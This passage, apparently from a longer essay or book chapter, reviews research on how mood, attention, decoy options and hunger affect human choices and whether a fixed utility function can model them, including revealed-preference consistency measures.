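Rutledge and colleagues tested the first half of this account in 2014, by asking people to rate their happiness repeatedly while they played for money. The version of their model in *Mood computational mechanisms underlying increased risk behavior in adolescent suicidal patients* is

$$\text{Happiness}_t = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{t} \gamma^{\,t-j}\left(\beta_1 CR_j + \beta_2 EV_j + \beta_3 RPE_j\right)$$

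where $CR$ is a certain reward the person took, $EV$ is the expected value of a gamble she took, and $RPE$ is the prediction error when the gamble paid out. The $\beta$s are weights, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes older events count for less. For example, if Ana gambles on an even chance of £10 or nothing, $EV$ is 5 and $RPE$ is either +5 or −5.

Eldar and colleagues report that happiness depended on whether things were going better than expected, not on people's total earnings. Rutledge's team found the same pattern in 18,420 people who played a game on their phones. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, then varied the size of rewards independently of their probability. Happiness depended on surprises about probability, which helped people learn which option to choose, but not on the size of the reward, which didn't help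 them learn this.

### A spin of the wheel

To find out whether mood changes how much people value later rewards, Eldar and Niv had 56 people play slot machines that paid 25 cents with a probability of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. Everyone then spun a wheel of fortune, which the experimenters had fixed so that half won $7 and half lost $7. The participants then played a new set of machines, and later chose between old and new machines with the same chance of paying out.

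On a scale from −5 to 5, happiness rose by 0.38 among the winners and fell by 0.97 among the losers. People whose questionnaire answers suggested unstable moods preferred the new machines if they had won and the old ones if they had lost. People with more stable moods showed no such bias.

The spin did not affect participants' estimates of how often each machine paid, which suggests that it changed how good the rewards themselves seemed. Eldar and Niv mention another possible explanation, that winners valued each additional 25 cents more because they were already richer. That would require additional money to become more valuable the more a person has, which contradicts most research.

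Later evidence on mood and learning is mixed. In both studies in *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories*, a wheel of fortune changed people's mood but not how often they chose the better option while learning. *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood* reports that an antidepressant caused positive mood to affect learning. In *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, everyday happiness was related at most to weaker learning from losses, and only in one of two tasks.

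### Trivia questions and risky offers

Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues (2018), in *Neuro-computational account of how mood fluctuations arise and affect decision making*, tested whether mood directly affects choice. Their participants, in groups of 15, 23 and 23, alternated between two unrelated tasks, the first of which was a trivia quiz. The experimenters rigged the quiz by making some stretches easier than others and sometimes marking wrong answers as correct.

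In the second task, participants could accept or decline a challenge to squeeze a handgrip with just the right force. They would win between €1 and €5 if they succeeded and lose between €1 and €5 if they failed. If they declined, they still had to squeeze, but for only 50 cents. They never learned whether a squeeze had succeeded, and they knew that the quiz was unrelated to this task.

The model that best fitted their choices was

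$$U(\text{accept}) = k_g\,pG - k_l\,(1-p)L$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $G$ and $L$ are the possible gain and loss, and $k_g$ and $k_l$ are the weights a person puts on them. Higher mood went with more weight on gains and less on losses. A fixed bonus for accepting, whatever the stakes, did not explain the data as well.

This explains why mood should matter mainly for close decisions. Suppose Ana has a 60% chance of success, could win €3 or lose €4, and normally sets both $k_g$ and $k_l$ to 1. Accepting is then worth 0.2 to her. If a good mood raises $k_g$ by 10% and lowers $k_l$ by 10%, accepting is worth 0.54, and if a bad mood does the opposite, it is worth −0.14. But if she could win €5 or lose €1, accepting would be worth more than 2 in either mood.

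The results fit this pattern. In the third group, the researchers estimated mood from brain activity before each offer. The chance of accepting was about 4 percentage points higher in the highest moods than in the lowest across all offers, and about 15 points higher for close ones. In the second group, who rated their own mood, happier people also accepted more often than the stakes predicted (p = 0.028).

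*Intracerebral mechanisms explaining the impact of incidental feedback on mood state* reports a similar shift in risky choices among 30 people with electrodes in their brains. In *Mood fluctuations shift cost–benefit tradeoffs in economic decisions*, Heerema, Carrillo and colleagues (2023) extended the design to rewards that require waiting or effort.

### How well the mood models hold up

*Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues, August 2026) is the most thorough check of these models so far. The researchers tested 163 volunteers, most of them twice, two weeks apart. Each volunteer did at least one of three tasks: a lottery task, a trivia quiz or a set of puzzles. The puzzles had no single right answer, so the experimenters could decide in advance when to say "correct".

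Good feedback improved mood in all three tasks, but only weakly. The average correlation between a person's mood and their last three results was 0.08 in the lottery, 0.21 in the quiz and 0.24 in the puzzles. Squaring these correlations suggests that recent results accounted for between 1% and 6% of the variation in mood. The chosen model fitted better than a straight-line drift in mood over time for about half the people in the lottery task and 70% in the other two.

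The correlations were slightly lower still when Carrillo and colleagues used prediction errors instead of results, and the best-fitting model left out expectations. This counts somewhat against the idea that mood is an average of surprises. An average of results stays high for as long as rewards do, while an average of surprises falls once expectations catch up. However, the researchers could measure expectations only roughly in the quiz and the puzzles.

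The weakest part of the theory is the claim that good mood makes later rewards seem better. The best-fitting model included such an effect, but its average size was not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.27). Estimates of the effect also varied more between a person's two sessions than between people, so it is hard to treat the bias as a stable trait. A person's baseline mood and sensitivity to feedback did remain fairly stable in the quiz and the puzzles.

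Carrillo and colleagues' simulations also raise doubts about the earlier quiz study. Vinckier and colleagues had asked about mood on only some trials and filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between the ratings. In the simulations, filling gaps this way favoured complicated models, including the one Vinckier and colleagues had selected, even when a simpler model had produced the data. The link between rated mood and accepting a challenge doesn't depend on which model is right, but it still needs independent confirmation. Vinckier and Pessiglione co-wrote all three papers.

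### Sports results and lottery tickets

Otto, Fleming and Glimcher tested the idea outside the laboratory in 2016, using lottery sales in New York City. People bought more tickets when local sports teams did better than expected, or when a sunny day followed a run of cloudy ones. As in the happiness experiments, the effect depended on surprise, since sunshine in a sunny week made less difference.

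This is useful evidence because people were spending their own money and didn't know anyone was studying them. However, the researchers did not measure anyone's mood. A win or a fine afternoon could also raise sales by bringing more people past shops that sell tickets. With so many sales, a shift can be statistically significant even if it is far too small to help predict one person's choices.

### Coins, hurry and sunshine

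Older experiments in social psychology suggested that trivial events could have much larger effects. In 1972, Isen and Levin left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones. As each caller left the booth, a woman dropped a folder of papers nearby. Of the 16 people who had found a dime, 14 helped her pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 who had not. The difference of 84 percentage points is larger even than the swing in the parole rulings.

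Within about five years, Blevins and Murphy, and then Weyant and Clark, repeated the original dime experiment and found no effect on helping. Levin and Isen, however, did find that people who had found a dime were more likely to post a letter left behind by someone else. Good mood may still have a small effect on helping, but the original numbers are not a reliable estimate of its size.

In the best-known experiment on hurry, published in 1973, Darley and Batson sent 40 theology students to another building to give a talk, past a man slumped in a doorway. Five of the eight students with time to spare offered help, as did ten of the 22 who were due immediately and one of the ten who were already late. The groups were small, so the exact percentages mean little.

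A few years later, Batson and another group of colleagues found that hurry reduced helping mainly when people believed their errand was important. They may have been weighing the man's needs against the consequences of being late. If so, hurry changes the options, because stopping now means keeping an audience waiting. A fixed utility function can represent this without any internal state, provided it counts lateness as part of the outcome.

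In 1983, Schwarz and Clore reported that people interviewed by telephone were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones. The difference disappeared if the interviewer first asked about the weather, as though people then discounted their mood. But in 2013, Lucas and Lawless examined answers from more than a million Americans and found no reliable effect of the day's weather on life satisfaction. Their finding makes a large general effect of weather unlikely, but it doesn't contradict the lottery result, which concerned unexpected sunshine and purchases.

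### A bitter drink and moral judgement

The clearest example of a shrinking effect comes from a 2011 experiment by Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz. They gave 57 people a bitter drink, a sweet drink or water, and asked how wrong various acts were, such as shoplifting or eating one's dead dog. People given the bitter drink judged the acts 1.09 standard deviations more harshly than those given water. With an effect of that size, a random person from the bitter group would be harsher than a random person from the water group about 78% of the time.

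Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, combined 11 replications with 1,137 participants. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average ratings were:

| Drink | Average wrongness |
| --- | --- |
| Bitter | 70.7 |
| Water | 68.9 |
| Sweet | 71.3 |

The gap between bitter and water is about 0.12 standard deviations, so if one person were picked at random from each group, the one from the bitter group would be harsher about 53% of the time. Some analyses still found this gap statistically significant. But people were just as harsh after fruit punch, so disgust is unlikely to be the reason. Participants rated the bitter drink 5.8 out of 7 for disgust, so the failure to replicate wasn't due to a mild drink. In the original experiment, conservatives had also seemed especially sensitive to the drink. The replications included only 142 conservatives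 in the relevant analysis, too few to rule out a modest effect in that group.

The original experiment's small size helps explain the exaggeration. After exclusions, it compared 15 people who drank the bitter liquid with 21 who drank water. With groups that small, a difference has to reach about 0.7 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.12, any experiment of this size that finds a significant difference will overstate the effect at least fivefold.

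Research on other kinds of disgust has had similar results. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 studies and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which fell to −0.01 after a correction for publication bias. *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?* (2020) repeated three experiments with 1,239 people and found no effect on whether they behaved badly. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people put a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water, and the ice-water group gave the most severe judgements. If there is a real effect, it may come from discomfort in general.

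### Would one mood variable be enough?

The evidence is strongest that recent successes and failures change how people say they feel, and moderate that a better mood makes people slightly more willing to take risks, mostly when the decision is close. A single mood variable that changes the weights on gains and losses could represent both the quiz results and the lottery sales. Vinckier and colleagues point out that mood may have separate positive and negative parts, because the two brain areas they studied carried partly independent information about it. Their participants rated mood on a single scale from bad to good, so the experiment couldn't settle this.

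In the slot machine experiment, the people with unstable moods were choosing between machines with the same chance of paying out, and their preference depended on how they had felt when they learned about each one. If that result is reliable, the utility function would need to include the person's state at the time of learning, not just their present mood. The same is true of the starlings that preferred food they had found when hungry.

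Mood is also harder to measure than hours since the last meal. Recent events explain so little of the variation in mood that a forecaster would probably have to ask Ana how she feels before each choice. Even then, including mood would improve the forecasts only slightly. Suppose she accepts 57.5% of close offers in her best mood and 42.5% in her worst, and is always in one or the other. It would typically take about 265 close offers before her record was 20 times as probable under a function that includes mood as under a fixed one. If the difference were four percentage points, as it was over all offers, it would take about 3,700. Most people spend most of their time between their best and worst moods, so the real numbers would be higher.

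## How attention and the options on offer change choices

Choices also change with where a person looks and what other options are available. We can combine attention with a fixed utility function fairly easily. The effect of other options is harder to include, because it can lead to choices that no utility function could produce if it depended only on the outcome and the person's internal state.

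### Evidence that builds up

Psychologists often describe a single decision with an evidence-accumulation model, like the one March and colleagues fitted to choices between tasty and healthy food. Suppose Ana is choosing between cake and salad. The model keeps a running total that rises with evidence for cake and falls with evidence for salad. It has three parts:

1. The starting point is the total before she considers the dishes. It is zero if she leans neither way.
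2. The rate is how fast the total moves on average. It is proportional to the gap between the utilities, $v = k(u_{cake} - u_{salad})$. Random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ per second also pushes the total up and down.
3. The thresholds are at $a$ and $-a$. She takes the cake if the total reaches $a$ first, and the salad if it reaches $-a$ first.

If the total starts at zero, the chance that she takes the cake is

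$$P(\text{cake}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av/\sigma^2}}$$

This is the softmax rule with the noise $\tau$ equal to $\sigma^2/2ak$. For choices between two dishes, the model predicts the same percentages as softmax, but it also predicts how long the choice takes. Close decisions take longer because the total drifts more slowly.

If the model is right, some choice noise comes from where people set their thresholds. Suppose Ana's utilities stay fixed at 1.0 for cake and 0.8 for the other option. With a noise of 0.5, she picks cake 60% of the time. If she is in a hurry and halves her thresholds, the noise doubles and she picks cake 55% of the time. If she keeps her usual thresholds but habit starts her halfway to the one for cake, she picks cake 82% of the time.

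### Looking at one option for longer

In 2010, Krajbich, Armel and Rangel published a version in which the option a person is looking at counts for more. The rate is $k(u_{cake} - \theta u_{salad})$ while Ana looks at the cake and $k(\theta u_{cake} - u_{salad})$ while she looks at the salad. Here $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the value of the dish she isn't looking at. The researchers estimated it at about 0.3 from an experiment that tracked people's gaze as they chose between snacks.

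Suppose today's salad is unusually good, so that cake is worth 1.0 and salad 0.95. With $\theta$ at 0.3, each moment spent looking at the cake contributes $1.0 - 0.285 = 0.715$ in favour of cake, and each moment on the salad contributes $0.3 - 0.95 = -0.65$. If her glances are short compared with the whole decision, only the average matters. With the noise at 0.2, it gives these results:

| Share of time looking at cake | Average evidence for cake | Chance of choosing cake |
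| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | −0.24 | 23% |
| 50% | +0.03 | 54% |
| 70% | +0.31 | 82% |

The utilities are 1.0 and 0.95 in every row, but looking longer at one dish turns a near-tie into a clear preference.

People may also look longer at a dish because they already favour it, so a correlation between looking and choosing is weak evidence that looking affects choice. In 2008, Armel, Beaumel and Rangel therefore controlled how long each food stayed on the screen. People were somewhat more likely to choose an appealing food when they saw it for longer, and less likely to choose an unappealing one. The model predicts both results because, in it, looking amplifies negative values as well as positive ones.

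Looking time therefore acts like one more state variable alongside a fixed set of utilities. Its main drawback for forecasting is that we usually learn where Ana looked only as she chooses. To forecast her choice, we would need something we can observe earlier that reliably predicts where she will look, such as which dish is at eye level.

### A worse option that helps a better one

Changing the menu can have a stranger effect. In an example from Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, a shopper is choosing a six-pack of beer, knowing only its price and its average quality rating from a blind taste test:

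| | Price | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target (T) | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor (C) | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy (D) | $1.80 | 40 |

The attraction effect occurs when adding a third option, D, to a choice between T and C raises T's share of choices. D costs the same as T but is worse, so nobody should want it. C is also better than D, but costs more.

Huber and his co-authors tested this with 153 business students and six kinds of product, including cars, restaurants and lotteries. Adding a decoy raised the target's share in 18 of 24 comparisons, by 9.2 percentage points on average. For example, one car's share rose from 44% to 66%. The groups that saw decoys had about 33 to 40 people each, so the figures for single products are imprecise.

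Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The targets' overall share fell from 56% to 53%. Students switched from the target to the competitor in 69 cases and switched to the target in 48. This difference was only marginally significant, perhaps because some students remembered their earlier answers.

### Why mood cannot explain it

Random utility models treat a person as a mixture of fixed rankings, one for each mood. Ana might prefer T in some moods and C in others, for example. Adding an option cannot raise another option's share under any such mixture, so changes in mood of this kind cannot explain the attraction effect.

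Let $u(x,s)$ be the utility of option $x$ in mood $s$, and ignore ties. With only T and C on offer, Ana takes T in exactly those moods where $u(T,s) > u(C,s)$. With D added, she takes T only in moods where $u(T,s) > u(C,s)$ and $u(T,s) > u(D,s)$. Every mood that meets both conditions also meets the first one, so

$$P(T \mid \{T,C,D\}) \le P(T \mid \{T,C\})$$

Suppose 40% of her moods favour T over C. Adding D can leave T's share at 40% or lower it. For the share to reach 55%, T would have to beat C in at least 55% of her moods. This holds however many moods there are and whatever causes them, including hunger, tiredness or the weather.

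It does assume that the menu doesn't alter the mood. If seeing D puts Ana in a mood that favours T, then T's share can rise. Experimenters who assign people to menus at random can expect the groups' moods to be similar beforehand, but not necessarily after people have seen the menus. The same goes for attention and beliefs.

Economists call this inequality "regularity". *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* distinguishes it from a stricter condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which a new option leaves the odds between the old ones unchanged. Softmax satisfies both conditions, but a mixture of moods must satisfy only regularity. Suppose T has 40% of choices and C has 60%, and a shop adds a near-copy of C that takes half of C's share. T still has 40%, but the odds between T and C change from 2:3 to 4:3. So mood can explain a change in the odds between T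 and C, but not a rise in T's share of all choices.

### How robust is the attraction effect?

*Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that decoys reliably changed the odds between the original options but only weakly raised the target's share of all choices. An earlier meta-analysis by Heath and Chatterjee, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, found that decoys raised this share, violating regularity, only when the target was the higher-quality brand.

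The attraction effect also seems to depend on presenting the options as numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) reported 38 studies in *The Limits of Attraction*. The effect was significant in four of the five studies that used only numbers, and in two of the five that added a picture or description. In 27 others, people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one feature for themselves, and none of these studies showed the effect.

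The clearest comparison used the same gambles in two formats. People chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, and the decoy was a 23% chance of $507. When the experimenters printed the probabilities as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $516 gamble from 14% to 28%. When they drew the probabilities as shaded areas on a wheel, the share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it.

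Experiments with real goods sometimes produced the opposite result. Adding a watered-down grape drink to a choice between cherry and grape reduced the share choosing the normal grape drink from 53% to 39%, although the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

Most of these studies were too small to rule out an effect of a few percentage points. But Frederick and his co-authors tabulate 19 of them together, which used products such as fruit, jelly beans and hotel rooms. Across those 19, the target's share fell by about six percentage points on average, and about 6% of people chose the decoy. So the decoys seem to have taken their share mostly from the option they resembled, which is consistent with a mixture of fixed rankings.

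Even the numerical results need careful interpretation. In an online survey about televisions, 29% of people chose the target without the decoy and 28% chose it with the decoy, while 16% chose the decoy itself. Frederick and colleagues found an attraction effect only after they assumed that people who chose the decoy were answering at random and removed the same number of answers from each of the other options.

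The best evidence from real shops is in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 3.6 million wine purchases in Britain. The researchers compared pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and the other better. When one wine was both cheaper and better than the average of the other wines on sale, preference shifted towards it by roughly 1%. The effect was much weaker among people who bought wine often, who may already have known what they liked. The analysis counted only purchases of the two wines in each pair, so it measures the odds between them and doesn't test regularity. The researchers also had to infer what was on the shelves from what other customers bought that day.

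People's internal state may affect how strongly they respond to the menu. *Caffeine's complex influence on the attraction effect* reports a larger attraction effect after 200 mg of caffeine when people chose between real products, but no support for an influence at 125 mg or when the choices were hypothetical. If this holds up, caffeine and the menu interact, so we can't simply add their separate effects. The mixed results make me doubt that the interaction is large.

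### Adjusting values to the range on offer

A utility function can represent the attraction effect if the utility it assigns to each option also depends on the other options available. With ten dishes, each dish appears in 512 possible menus, so a full table would need 5,120 utilities for every internal state. Several theories replace this table with a short rule.

One rule comes from neuroscience. In divisive normalisation, a brain cell's response depends on its own input divided by the activity of the cells around it. In 2013, Louie, Khaw and Glimcher applied this to choice. A simple version of their formula is

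$$v_i = \frac{u_i}{c + \sum_j u_j}$$

where $u_i$ is the fixed utility of option $i$, the sum covers everything on offer, $c$ is a constant, and the person chooses using $v_i$. Suppose cake is worth 1.0, salad 0.8 and fruit 0.6, with $c$ at 1 and softmax noise of 0.05. With only cake and salad available, the normalised values are 0.357 and 0.286, and Ana takes the salad 19% of the time. Adding fruit shrinks them to 0.294 and 0.235. The smaller gap makes mistakes more likely, so she takes the salad 22% of the time, even though she now also takes fruit 7% of the time.

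Normalisation can therefore break regularity even when the underlying utilities stay fixed. It is uncertain whether people's choices follow the formula, since Gluth and colleagues failed to reproduce the original human result in 2020. In this version, adding fruit also makes salad a more likely choice only because salad is worth less than cake. The formula ignores which dish the fruit resembles, although resemblance is central to the attraction effect.

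A rule that adjusts price and quality separately does better. It scores each beer on each feature, from 0 for the worst on offer to 1 for the best, and adds the scores. Without the decoy, T scores 1 for price and 0 for quality, C scores the reverse, and they tie. The decoy's quality of 40 widens the range from 20 points to 30, so T now scores $10/30$ for quality and beats C by 1.33 to 1. This may be why the effect is weaker with photographs, which give people no numerical range for a decoy to widen.

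But under this rule a worse decoy should help the target more. If D's quality were 30, T would score 1.5. Huber and colleagues tried both kinds of decoy and found that each raised the target's share by about 13 points, so they concluded that range alone did not fully explain the effect. The rule also gives C and D the same score, although hardly anybody chose the decoys.

### Decision field theory

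Decision field theory is an evidence-accumulation model in which attention moves between features instead of options. Busemeyer and Townsend proposed it in 1993, and with Roe they extended it to three or more options in 2001. In outline, each option has a level of support $A_i$, which changes from moment to moment:

$$A_i(t+1) = s\,A_i(t) - \sum_{j \ne i} b_{ij} A_j(t) + w_i(t)$$

1. The person attends to one feature, such as price. The term $w_i(t)$ is how much better option $i$ is on that feature than the average of the others.
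2. Each option keeps a fraction $s$ of its earlier support.
3. Options suppress each other, more strongly when they are similar, so $b_{ij}$ is larger for T and D than for C and D.
4. Attention moves at random to another feature, and the steps repeat until one option reaches a threshold or time runs out.

T beats the decoy, D, so D's support tends to become negative. If D's support is −2 and $b_{TD}$ is 0.1, the second term adds 0.2 to T's support. C is too different from D to get much of this boost. The values of price and quality stay fixed, and T gains only from the way the options compete.

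Usher and McClelland (2004) objected that a brain cell with little activity should stop suppressing its neighbours, not boost them. In the theory, the boost also builds up over time, which predicts a stronger attraction effect when people deliberate for longer. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2024) instead found that the effect declined as people revised their first choices.

### Learning from the menu

Sometimes a menu carries information about the dishes on it. In a thought experiment by Luce and Raiffa, a diner offered salmon or steak picks the salmon. When he hears that the restaurant also serves frog legs, he switches to steak. A restaurant that serves frog legs probably has a good chef, who is less likely to burn a steak.

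In *Rational inference of relative preferences*, Srivastava and Schrater build a theory of choice in which people learn which option turned out best in each kind of situation, without ever observing utilities directly, and use the menu to judge which situation they are in. Suppose a diner's desirability is 0.7 for salmon and 0.3 for steak in a cheap restaurant, and the reverse in a good one. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that the restaurant is cheap, the expected desirability of salmon is $0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$ and that of steak is 0.58, so he orders steak.

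Srivastava and Schrater conclude that no absolute utilities can account for the diner's choices. This is true if each dish on the menu must have a single utility. But if a well-cooked steak and a burnt one count as different outcomes, a fixed utility function explains the switch, because only his beliefs changed.

They explain the attraction effect similarly, saying that the decoy brings to mind situations in which the target was the better choice. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* (Forsgren, Mandl and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2025), 302 people repeatedly chose one of three shapes and earned its area minus its price. One shape always had a decoy, and the experimenters varied how often that shape was the best choice. They measured choices on 12 rounds, mixed in with the others, in which the decoy didn't help to identify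 the best shape.

On those rounds, the fitted line shows that people chose the shape with the decoy about 48% of the time if it had never been the best before, and about 60% if it always had been. So people seem to learn whether a decoy is a useful clue. But beliefs can't easily explain the whole attraction effect. A shopper who reads the price and quality of all three beers learns nothing more about T from seeing D, unless she suspects that the ratings leave something out.

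### Why an uneaten steak might matter

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why evolution would produce people whose utility depends on the choice set. In their examples of temptation, cashews are hard to resist in a bowl on the table but easy to leave in the cupboard, and a salad is less appealing next to a sizzling steak.

Their answer starts from the fact that people judge some risks better than others. Our ancestors could learn whether this year's hunting was dangerous, but not how likely a famine was, because famines were rare. Suppose that, given these errors, an ancestor did best to hunt for a steak unless he thought hunting would lower his chance of survival by more than 10 percentage points. If a steak was already in front of him, he did best to eat it unless he thought eating it would lower that chance by more than 40 points.

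If survival has a utility of 1, giving eating a pleasure of 0.1 leads a person to hunt when he should, but to leave too many steaks uneaten. A pleasure of 0.4 fixes the second problem but makes him go on too many dangerous hunts. Natural selection can get both decisions right with a pleasure of 0.1 for eating and a penalty of 0.3 for leaving a visible steak uneaten. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that, in their model, if no single value for eating gives the right rule in both situations, the best utility function includes such a penalty.

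With this kind of utility function, an extra option can leave a person worse off. If the same penalty applied to Ana, a salad worth 0.8 would be worth only 0.5 with cake in view, so she might pay to eat in a canteen without cake. In Kreps's model, by contrast, an extra dish never makes a menu worse. The penalty is mathematically possible, but this argument is not evidence that it exists. The argument also concerns tempting options, so a decoy that nobody wants should carry little or no penalty.

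### Choosing by different properties

In papers published from 2013 onwards, the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List keep one fixed ranking but apply it to sets of properties instead of whole options. Only some properties motivate a person in each context. She prefers $x$ to $y$ if she ranks the set of motivating properties $x$ has above the set $y$ has.

Suppose cake is tasty, while salad is healthy and quick because it is next to the till. On a normal day, only taste and health motivate Ana, and she ranks {tasty} above {healthy}, so she chooses cake. When she is late, speed also motivates her, and she ranks {healthy, quick} above {tasty}, so she chooses salad. Her ranking of sets of properties is the same on both days. We could describe March and colleagues' hungry participants similarly, by saying that health motivated them less.

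Some properties of an option depend on what else is on offer. For example, T is clearly better than another option only when D is available. If that property motivates Ana, perhaps because it makes her choice easy to justify, adding D can make her switch from C to T.

Dietrich and List's theory does rule out some changes in preference. If a new context only adds a motivating property that neither of two dishes has, it can't change Ana's preference between them. So if being late only makes speed matter, it shouldn't affect her choice between two dishes that both take twenty minutes. As with hunger, though, we have to identify what motivates Ana before she chooses. For the attraction effect, the reasons she gave for earlier choices might show whether being "clearly better than something else" matters to her.

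## How closely a utility function fits human choices

Most of the effects described so far come from experiments designed to produce them, so they don't show how well a utility function fits ordinary choices. Economists check this partly by looking for choices that contradict each other and by comparing a theory's forecasts with the best possible forecasts.

### Looking for contradictions

Suppose Ana spends €10 on food for the office on Monday and another €10 on Friday. On Monday a slice of cake costs €2 and a salad costs €1, and she buys four slices and two salads. By Friday the prices have swapped, and she buys two slices and four salads.

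| | Four slices, two salads | Two slices, four salads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost on Monday | €10 (bought) | €8 |
| Cost on Friday | €8 | €10 (bought) |

On both Monday and Friday, she could have bought the other day's basket and had €2 left for more food, so each day she seems to prefer the basket she bought. If more food is always better, no fixed utility function produces both purchases.

Let $x_i$ be the basket someone buys at prices $p_i$. Economists call $x_i$ revealed preferred to $x_j$ if she could have afforded $x_j$ at the time, meaning that $p_i \cdot x_i \ge p_i \cdot x_j$. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a chain of such comparisons leads from $x_i$ to $x_j$, then $x_i was not strictly cheaper than $x_j$ when she bought $x_j$. If her purchases satisfy GARP, some continuous utility function that increases with every good fits all of them. This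 result is Afriat's theorem, which *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences* applies to choices about sharing money.

A single small slip violates GARP, so Afriat also proposed a measure of how bad the violations are, the critical cost efficiency index. It is the largest number $e$, up to 1, at which the cycles disappear when we count $x_i$ as revealed preferred to $x_j$ only if

$$e\,(p_i \cdot x_i) \ge p_i \cdot x_j$$

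The index measures how far we have to shrink the budgets to remove the contradictions. Ana's index is 0.8. With €8 instead of €10 each day, she could only just have afforded the basket she bought on the other day, so neither purchase shows a strict preference. Economists usually take this to mean that she wasted up to 20% of her money.

If Ana was hungry on Monday but not on Friday, a state-dependent utility function removes the conflict between her two purchases, because we test hungry and fed purchases separately and no longer compare the two. But any split makes contradictions harder to find. Fifty purchases form 1,225 pairs, while two groups of 25 form only 600, so splitting the purchases at random could also raise her score. The higher score is evidence that hunger matters only if splitting by hunger raises it more than random splits of the same size do.

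Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, questions the usual interpretation of the index as wasted income and shows that a person with less stable preferences can get a better score. Part of the difficulty is that breaking one link is enough to remove a cycle. Suppose Friday's basket would have cost €9.50 on Monday, and Monday's would have cost €6 on Friday. Ana's index is then 0.95, although she passed up a saving of €4 on Friday.

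A good score also means little if contradictions were unlikely. In *Gorman revisited*, a utility function fits the purchases of 326 out of 342 households, or about 95%. But if a household's spending rises every year while relative prices hardly move, it could never have afforded a later year's basket in an earlier year, so a utility function will fit its purchases whatever it buys. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing budgets that often cross.

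### Typical scores

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2011; journal version 2014) reports the best-known large experiment. Participants from a representative panel of Dutch households each divided 25 budgets between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. The prices of the accounts varied from one budget to the next.

The average index in the Dutch sample was 0.881, and about 45% of people scored above 0.95. In an earlier experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley, the average was 0.954, even though they faced more budgets and so had more chances to contradict themselves. Among the Dutch participants, people with high incomes scored about 0.03 higher than people with low incomes, and young people about 0.05 higher than old people. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, after allowing for income and education.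 This suggests that the index measures something that matters outside the laboratory, though it doesn't show that consistency increases wealth.

People choose much more consistently than chance would predict. In the experiment on physicians, which used similar budgets, 25,000 simulated people who chose at random had an average index of 0.60. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* reports that none of its participants satisfied GARP exactly, but their median number of violations was 59, compared with about 4,570 for random choosers. The participants' median index was about 0.96 on the scale used here.

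However, a good score doesn't show that someone is choosing carefully. According to *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, even a microscopic worm chooses its food as if it were maximising utility. A consistent person can also make poor choices. If the two accounts are equally likely to pay out, putting more in the more expensive one is a mistake, because swapping the amounts would give the same chances of the same payouts and leave money over. Someone who always puts everything in the left-hand account makes this mistake whenever that account costs more, but still satisfies GARP.

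The index is also unreliable for comparing individuals. Nitsch et al. (2022) found that such measures had low reliability in eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants in total. If Ana scores 0.85 and Sam 0.95 today, their order could easily reverse next month.

### Hungry people and hungry monkeys

If hunger disrupts people's decision-making, their consistency scores should fall. If it only changes what they want, they should choose differently but about as consistently as before.

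Shabat-Simon, Shuster and colleagues (2018), in *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger*, tested how hunger affects the choices of students in Tel Aviv. The students fasted for 12 hours before each of two morning sessions, a week apart, and got breakfast at one of them. In each session they divided tokens between two accounts 50 times, chose between gambles and certain rewards, and accepted or refused offers to share money or sweets. The researchers analysed data from 46 people.

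Hunger had no detectable effect on consistency. On a scale where 0 is perfectly consistent, the average inconsistency was 0.05 when people were hungry and 0.07 when they had eaten. Based on the spread of the scores, the 95% range for the effect of hunger runs from a decrease in inconsistency of about 0.07 to an increase of about 0.03. So the data rule out a large loss of consistency, but not a small one. Most people were already close to perfectly consistent, so an improvement would be hard to detect.

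Shabat-Simon and colleagues also conclude that hunger makes people take more risks, but their evidence is much weaker. Participants chose the money gamble 32% of the time when hungry and 31% when fed. The researchers found an effect only when they measured hunger using alpha-amylase, an enzyme in saliva that rises after a meal. In the session without breakfast, people whose enzyme levels rose less were more likely to gamble. Alpha-amylase may not measure hunger alone, because it also responds to the time of day and nervous system activity, and its levels were unrelated to how hungry people said they were.

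The result could also be explained by people choosing less randomly, without any new taste for risk. Their response to a gamble's average payout changed with the enzyme and was more than twice as strong at the hungry end of the scale as at the other end. Less randomness in their choices would also make that response stronger.

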